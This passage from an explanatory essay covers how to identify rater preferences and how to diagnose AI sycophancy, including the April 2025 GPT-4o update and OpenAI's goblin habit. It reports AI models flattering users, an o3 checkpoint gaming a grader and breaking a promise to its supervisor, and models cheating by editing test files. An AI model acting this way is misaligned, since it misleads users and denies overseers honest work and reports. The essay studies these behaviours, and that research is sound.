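| The one he has at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one step |
| Every evaluation he could come to have | Leave him alone |

Satisfying Bob's starting evaluation looks safe here, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will act to keep him one. The last row is a rule that Carroll and colleagues propose. It allows the system to influence a person only if the person would not rate the result worse than doing nothing under any evaluation they could come to hold. In several of their examples, the rule permits only inaction. They compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

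Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the third row because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first row.

We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence on Bob is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, as education often is. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same ambiguity in behaviour. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, the purchase could mean either that they now want it or that the advertisement overrode what they want.

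### Three meanings of "preference"

"Preference" can mean an immediate choice, a choice made after learning the relevant facts, or an option that a person would endorse after careful thought. The same rater could have a v of 1.0 in the first sense, 0.2 in the second and −0.5 in the third. Each of the three rows in the first table would then be correct for a different meaning of preference.

The economic tradition of revealed preference infers what people want from their immediate choices. It has the advantage that nobody else decides which of a person's choices count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. Respecting her immediate choice means placing the order. Armstrong and Mindermann accept revealed preference as a good approximation in many cases, but object that failing to reach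 a goal doesn't prove that a person wanted to fail.

Researchers who try to correct for mistakes aim for informed choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes several versions of this approach. Some welfare economists exclude choices made under conditions such as addiction, and other writers propose "laundered" preferences, with the biases removed. The paper objects that each version needs a standard from outside the preferences to decide what to exclude. This objection is weak when a rater has missed a false date, because almost everyone would count that as a mistake. It is stronger when someone wants comfort after a quarrel, because people can reasonably disagree about whether that wish distorts the person's judgement.

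**Considered endorsement** is the target of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Carroll and colleagues group it with proposals that privilege one evaluation, which someone must then choose. Another candidate is the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Armstrong and Mindermann consider philosophical proposals of this kind underdefined and disputed. A developer who waits for people's later views also can't assume those views are better, because the assistant may have shaped them.

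Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They claim that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. They would instead align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and everyone affected should help negotiate those standards. Under such a standard, an assistant could correct a user's mistake even if the user would rather not hear it.

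This proposal changes what raters should look for but does not remove the identification problem. A rater who judges whether an answer meets a standard of accuracy can still miss an error that is stated confidently. The observed judgement is again a sum, with the rater's view of the standard in place of v. But the standard can make some biases easier to find, because researchers can check accuracy without knowing what the rater wants.

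### How extra data and assumptions can help

The identification problem arises when all the choices are of a single kind, but developers can collect other kinds. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other leaves open. They warn that most of the sources they studied leave similar things undetermined within a single task. A useful second source therefore has to change either the bias or the preference while holding the other fixed.

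In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann note that Alice's motive would become clear if she knew Bob's cards. If his hand were weaker than hers, she would call to win the money or fold to let him win.

Showing raters the verified answer, as in the earlier hedging experiment, does the same for preference data. For wrong answers, the difference between uninformed and informed raters shows how much the choice depended on not knowing the verified answer. If the log-odds are 1.0 in the uninformed group and 0.2 in the informed group, missing information accounts for 0.8. Ordinary comparisons could not estimate this difference, however many were collected, but about 500 independent comparisons per group would estimate it to within about ±0.26.

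This design identifies informed choice, provided the information doesn't introduce a new bias, such as raters picking the hedged version because they think the researchers expect it. Experiments on choices alone can't rule out that informed raters consistently choose what they don't want, but rejecting that possibility takes only a weak assumption that people make about one another every day.

Asking users again later comes closer to showing what they endorse on reflection than their immediate choice does. A user who approved of an answer on Monday may reject it on Friday, after acting on it. But the change could come from new facts, a different mood or the assistant's influence, for example. Randomly giving some people a different assistant, or none, would identify that influence but not show whether it was good for them.

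Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. Researchers could test this by comparing prompt writers with other raters. Including other raters who share the writer's belief would help separate the effect of writing the prompt from the effect of holding the belief. Suppose the log-odds in favour of agreement are 1.0 for prompt writers, 0.7 for other people who share the belief and 0.2 for people who don't. Writing the prompt then accounts for 0.3 and sharing the belief for up to 0.5. The 0.5 is less certain because researchers can't assign beliefs at random, and people who share a belief may also differ in other ways. The remaining 0.2 could reflect a liking for supportive answers or errors that the raters missed.

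Comparing ratings from people who wrote the prompts with ratings from outside raters doesn't show which group is biased. People who wrote the prompts may enjoy hearing that they are right, but they also know better what they needed from the answer. An outside rater can probably judge whether a historical date is correct more reliably than whether a reply helped someone through a difficult week.

Randomising a feature means adding it to a randomly chosen copy of an answer, which gives raters counterfactual pairs like those used to test reward models. If the copy with bold type beats the plain one 65% of the time, the bold type caused the preference, and its effect is 0.62 in log-odds. That figure is still the sum of v and b, because raters may like the layout (v) or assume that the bold copy contains better information (b).

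Combining random assignment with telling raters that both copies contain the same words can separate these possibilities. If the bold copy then wins only 52% of the time, its log-odds fall to 0.08. That would mean most of the original effect came from a mistaken belief about the content, and the remainder is closer to a genuine liking for the layout. This result would explain only the raters' choices, since a trained model may use bold type for other reasons.

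When experiments are impractical, a developer can state an assumption and report the range of preferences consistent with it. In the confidence example, suppose the developer assumes that bias favours confident answers by no more than 0.6 and never favours hedged ones. Then v lies between 0.4 and 1.0, so raters prefer confidence to some extent. If the bias could be as large as 1.5, the range runs from −0.5 to 1.0, and the developer can no longer tell from the data which version raters prefer.

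## Finding the cause of a trained model's behaviour

Telling raters the correct answer, or changing one feature of a response, can show why people choose it. Similar experiments can show why a trained model gives it. Suppose again that a user writes "I think the answer is X", X is wrong, and the model replies "You're right". User preference, system bias and reward hacking are broad explanations, and an investigator can more easily test five narrower ones:

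- Users want agreement, and training has taught the model to provide it.
- The system prompt or a personality setting asks for agreement.
- The model imitates agreeable people in its pretraining text.
- A biased reward has made agreement a habit.
- The model believes that its grader rewards agreement, and acts on that belief.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the investigator changes only one thing. The last row covers the case where the model would have answered X anyway, which is an ordinary mistake and not sycophancy.

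| Explanation | The user states a different view | Neutral system prompt | Checkpoint from before preference training | Raters learn that X is wrong | The model comes to believe that its grader rewards corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users want it | Reply follows the new view | Still agrees | Agrees less | They still pick agreement | Still agrees |
| The prompt asks for it | Follows the new view | Agrees less | Agrees if it can follow the prompt | No prediction | Still agrees |
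| Imitation | Follows the new view | Still agrees | Agrees about as much | No prediction | Still agrees |
| Biased reward | Follows the new view | Still agrees | Agrees less | They pick the correction | Still agrees |
| Pursuit of the grader's approval | Follows the new view | Depends on what the prompt implies about the grader | Agrees less | No prediction | Agrees less |
| The model believes X | Still answers X | Still answers X | Often makes the same mistake | No prediction | Still answers X |

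User preference and a biased reward are two possible explanations for a model's tendency to agree with users, and they differ only in what they imply about the raters. Training rewarded agreement in both cases, so experiments on the model alone can't show which explanation is right. For the same reason, people's choices alone can't show whether they have a preference or a bias.

The raters column covers what people choose, not how a model behaves after retraining on those choices. Retraining on informed raters' choices could make a model agree less regardless of why it agreed before, so a successful repair would not identify the cause.

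These predictions are simplified. For example, a habit may be weaker under an unfamiliar system prompt, and a new prompt can lead a model to imitate a different kind of person.

Imitation has some experimental support. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants pick up traits from human characters they resemble. In one test, the trait was to start talking like a pirate when the user became rude. The effect was weaker in GPT-4.1 than in Kimi K2.6, the main model tested, but how much GPT-4.1 learned still differed clearly between helpful characters and dismissive, sarcastic or sabotaging ones.

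The beginnings of sycophancy also appear early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a direction for sycophancy in the internal activations of a pretraining checkpoint trained on 210 billion tokens. When the researchers applied this direction to a version of the open model Olmo 3 that had completed DPO, its sycophancy score, as rated by a judge model, rose by 16 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of that model's ordinary sycophancy comes from pretraining, because the researchers induced the increase themselves.

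### When several causes act together

A reply can have more than one explanation, and an investigator who changes only one thing can then be misled. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to accept harmful requests and compared it with the original under three system prompts.

| System prompt | Original model accepts | Fine-tuned model accepts |
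|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 0% | 26.2% |
| Accept harmful requests | 76.1% | 100% |

Adding the instruction to refuse cut the fine-tuned model's acceptance rate by 74 points. That drop alone doesn't establish whether fine-tuning or the missing instruction caused the model to accept requests. But the original model refused every request without the instruction, so fine-tuning had produced the behaviour, even though the prompt could suppress most of it. In the original model, the instruction to accept produced most of the behaviour without any training.

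Two causes can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a model would agree with a mistaken user 10% of the time, and that a biased reward and a friendly system prompt each multiply the odds of agreement by 20. Either one alone raises the rate to 69%, and both together raise it to 98%. An investigator who removes only the prompt, or only the effect of the reward, still sees 69% agreement and may conclude that the cause they removed hardly matters.

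How much each cause contributes depends on the order in which the investigator adds the causes. The first adds 59 percentage points to agreement and the second adds 29, although both have the same effect on the odds. Reporting how far agreement falls when one cause is absent, and which other causes were present, is therefore more informative than naming a single cause.

A biased reward can even depend on imitation, since it can amplify agreement only if the base policy sometimes agrees.

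### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from OpenAI.

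The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that look safe separately can cause problems together. The primary reward scores a correction one point higher than agreement, while two new signals each score agreement two points higher than a correction. Each new signal used gets 20% of the total weight, and the primary reward gets the rest. The correction still scores 0.4 points higher overall when one new signal is added, but agreement scores 0.2 points higher when both are. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time and β is 4, training with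 either new signal alone produces a policy that agrees 8% of the time, and training with both produces one that agrees 49% of the time.

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the release, and they conflicted. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, so good results were weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

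The second kind was an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed over 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. If OpenAI assigned the versions at random, as is usual in A/B tests, this is good evidence that the new version caused the better reactions. It doesn't show that users would have approved of the answers after more thought.

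The third kind of evidence came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside formal testing, but they leave different impressions of how much OpenAI knew. The company decided to release the update because users in the test had reacted positively, and it later called that decision wrong.

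OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A new prompt can reduce sycophancy that came from training, just as the instruction to refuse reduced harmful answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. So even if the new prompt worked, that would not show that the old one had caused the sycophancy.

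Restoring the earlier model is better evidence. If sycophancy fell afterwards, something in the update had increased it. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so we can't tell from it whether the thumbs-up signal was responsible. To find out, OpenAI could train otherwise identical models with and without that signal. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight models, and OpenAI's accounts report no such experiment. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that teams at OpenAI blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked.

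Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. That version is therefore not a clean baseline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The April changes can't explain all of the sycophancy, even if they explain why it became worse.

User preference is probably part of the explanation. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, although OpenAI's most vocal users complained about it immediately after the release. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement, but it is impossible to tell from the complaints alone. OpenAI pointed out that one default personality can't suit all 500 million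 people who use ChatGPT each week.

### Where the goblins came from

The cause of a less serious habit was easier to trace. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed this in November 2025 but didn't find it alarming until the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

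The first clue came from ChatGPT's personality settings. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest. This ruled out a trend affecting all of ChatGPT equally, but left at least three possible causes: the prompt itself, training for the personality, or differences in what the people who chose the setting asked about.

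OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked. This supports the claim that training rewarded the habit. Differences between tasks can't explain the gap, because Codex compared outputs for the same task.

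But the outputs with and without goblins also differed in other ways. Those that mentioned a goblin may have been more playful overall, so the reward could have favoured playfulness in general. Adding "goblin" to otherwise identical answers would have tested whether the word itself raised the score. Knowing which of the two the reward favoured matters less for predicting what training would do. OpenAI does not report the number of data sets or the average difference in reward.

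OpenAI then tracked how often the model used the creature words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Use rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the Nerdy reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training to other conversations. This is plausible, but something else in the training run could have raised both rates. Training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations.

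*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post, reports that use of "goblin" fell by 3.2% under the default personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while it rose almost fortyfold under Nerdy. The reported fall is unconfirmed, but if it is correct, the spread that OpenAI saw in its training samples had not yet increased use of the word for most users.

GPT-5.5 provides the strongest evidence that the prompt was not necessary for the behaviour. OpenAI released it without a Nerdy setting, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did when that setting was not in use. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company describes a loop in which a reward makes a phrase more common, developers reuse the model's outputs as training examples, and further training makes the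 phrase more common still. The presence of these words in the data shows that this could have happened, but not how much it contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI also instructed Codex not to mention such creatures. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice in a system prompt that OpenAI published on GitHub, so outsiders could check it. The evidence about rewards and training data comes only from OpenAI.

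OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if a later model didn't mention goblins, it would be unclear which step had worked. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more precise test. In its experiments, a policy picks up a judge model's preference for one animal over another through the judge's scores. The researchers split the reward into a part common to judges with different preferences and a part on which those judges differ. When they removed only the part that differed, the policy changed as much as before but no longer picked up the preference. The removed part accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in reward, so a small component of the reward can transmit a trait while the rest trains the policy on the task.

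### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Zhao and colleagues independently tested whether behaviour learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to mention goblins, reason briefly, flatter users or cheat on coding tests. For each behaviour, they trained a separate copy under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 models in total. They then measured how narrowly the behaviour had stayed with its prompt:

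narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

If a model mentions goblins 90% of the time under its training prompt and 80% of the time under other prompts, the narrowness is only 10 percentage points. If it mentions them 5% of the time under other prompts, the narrowness is 85 points.

Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while behaviour learned under some more unusual prompts mostly appeared only under those prompts. Before training, Zhao and colleagues had measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state. Prompts that moved them further produced narrower behaviour, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers explain this with a default persona that influences the model under every prompt, so that training affects many contexts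 if it changes this persona but not if it changes only a prompt-specific one.

The sycophancy training is especially relevant to "You're right". In every training example the user had proposed a correct solution, and the model learned to praise the user before solving the problem. The test then measured how often the model confirmed incorrect solutions. A model can therefore learn to agree with incorrect solutions even if its training examples contain only correct ones.

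Earlier training also affected how far later habits spread. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, and then trained the same habit with one, the average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Some of that fall is unsurprising because the model had already learned to mention goblins without a prompt. But training on a different behaviour first also made later habits spread more widely.

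These results make OpenAI's explanation more credible but don't confirm it. They show that goblin mentions can spread from one prompt to others, but most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on much smaller models, whereas OpenAI described a spread during reinforcement learning. How far we would expect the habit to spread from the Nerdy personality also depends on how close that personality was to the default one in OpenAI's models, which outsiders can't measure.

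### Teaching a model opposite beliefs about its grader

The goblin evidence is consistent with a habit that formed without the model representing its reward. A model could also have used creature words because it believed its grader rewarded them. That would be reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor after release.

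Sometimes a model's written reasoning reveals reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4. However, a model may act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, or it may recognise a conflict like this one as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

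In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers written as though a particular claim were true. The blind audits described earlier used similar documents to plant a hidden objective.

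Teaching a model one belief about its grader is not enough to show whether the model is trying to please the grader or users. Suppose the model learns from documents that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python. It may start using them to please the grader, or because it infers that users will like them too. The researchers saw this second effect in early tests. They solved the problem by training two copies of the model. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse.

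*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the team's shorter account, defines the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬f is its opposite. G is the grader, and D is whoever disagrees with it, such as users or the developer. The first term is how often the model produces f when it believes that the grader wants f and D doesn't. The second is how often it produces f when those beliefs are reversed. The score is zero for a model that ignores both G and D, 100 percentage points for one that always sides with the grader, and −100 for one that always sides with D.

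For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

### The o3 checkpoints

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve o3's capabilities, with no safety training. They tested three coding-style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They put the grader's preference in conflict with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional EU law that served as a control.

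The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the first checkpoint to the last against all three opponents. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the gap between grader and users probably fell on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model could finish a task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. One copy learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

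| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. But it had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The large effect came from the other copy, which became far more honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that copy could easily mistake its good behaviour for a commitment to honesty.

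The late checkpoint might have had a larger gap simply because it remembered the documents better. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. They repeated the analysis using only responses in which the model correctly recalled what the grader or its opponent wanted. The average gap still rose, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on the ten tests added to the original four, so the check is weak for individual tests. Using raw rates instead of log-odds gave the same trend.

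### Checking the method on known reward hackers

To test whether the method measures what it claims to, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different target: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right target for all three. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that this copy had still moved towards users compared with the original model.

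A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained with reinforcement learning to pass coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. This is consistent with Redwood's earlier impression that the training had affected the Kimi model less.

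The original gpt-oss-120b's gap of 33 points is hard to interpret on its own. If documents about graders were more believable than documents about users, they could create a gap without any reward-seeking. A change in the gap between two versions of a model that read the same documents is better evidence, because differences between the documents affect both versions.

The method has other limits. The researchers measured the rise over training in one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also change more about the model than the intended belief. A small gap might mean that a model doesn't seek reward, or only that it failed to recall the documents during the task. The researchers had to revise the documents and training procedure many times before the results were reliable. A more capable model might also recognise that its beliefs had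 been planted.

Højmark and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic, which found internal signals during the training of Claude Fable 5 that tracked how easily the model could exploit an environment for reward. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Steering avoids planting a false belief in the model, but Anthropic, like OpenAI, was investigating its own model.

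### Reward-seeking without reward hacking

Reward-seeking describes why a model acts, while reward hacking describes how it gains reward. A model can do either without the other.

A habit can exploit a flawed reward even if the model has no belief about a grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. If skipping a test counts as passing, training will reinforce the habit. In another example, a one-point error in the reward model raised the policy's rate of saying "You're right" from 30% to 54%. Changing what the model believes about its grader would not necessarily change either behaviour.

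A reward-seeking model can behave exactly as its developers intended. If its grader recognises and rewards correct answers, there is no flaw to exploit and the model will try to answer correctly. Its behaviour would look the same as that of a model that aims to give correct answers for their own sake. The two would behave differently only if the grader made mistakes or was absent, or if the reward-seeking model thought the grader rewarded something else.

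Reward hacking and sensitivity to beliefs about the grader often occur together, as in the Redwood models, where training that rewarded cheating also increased this sensitivity. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than that one trick. But a model that learned a narrower trick could hack its reward and still score low on the grader gap, so a low score doesn't prove that the reward was sound.

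The same design could test why a model replies "You're right". One copy of the model would learn that its grader rewards agreement while users want corrections, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy agreed with mistaken users far more often, seeking the grader's approval would explain part of its sycophancy. If both agreed equally often, habit, imitation or the system prompt would be more likely explanations, as long as both copies could recall what they had learned. Højmark and colleagues did not run this test, and their coding results may not carry over to it. They suggest that a model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training, but rely on simple rules for satisfying users in ordinary conversation.
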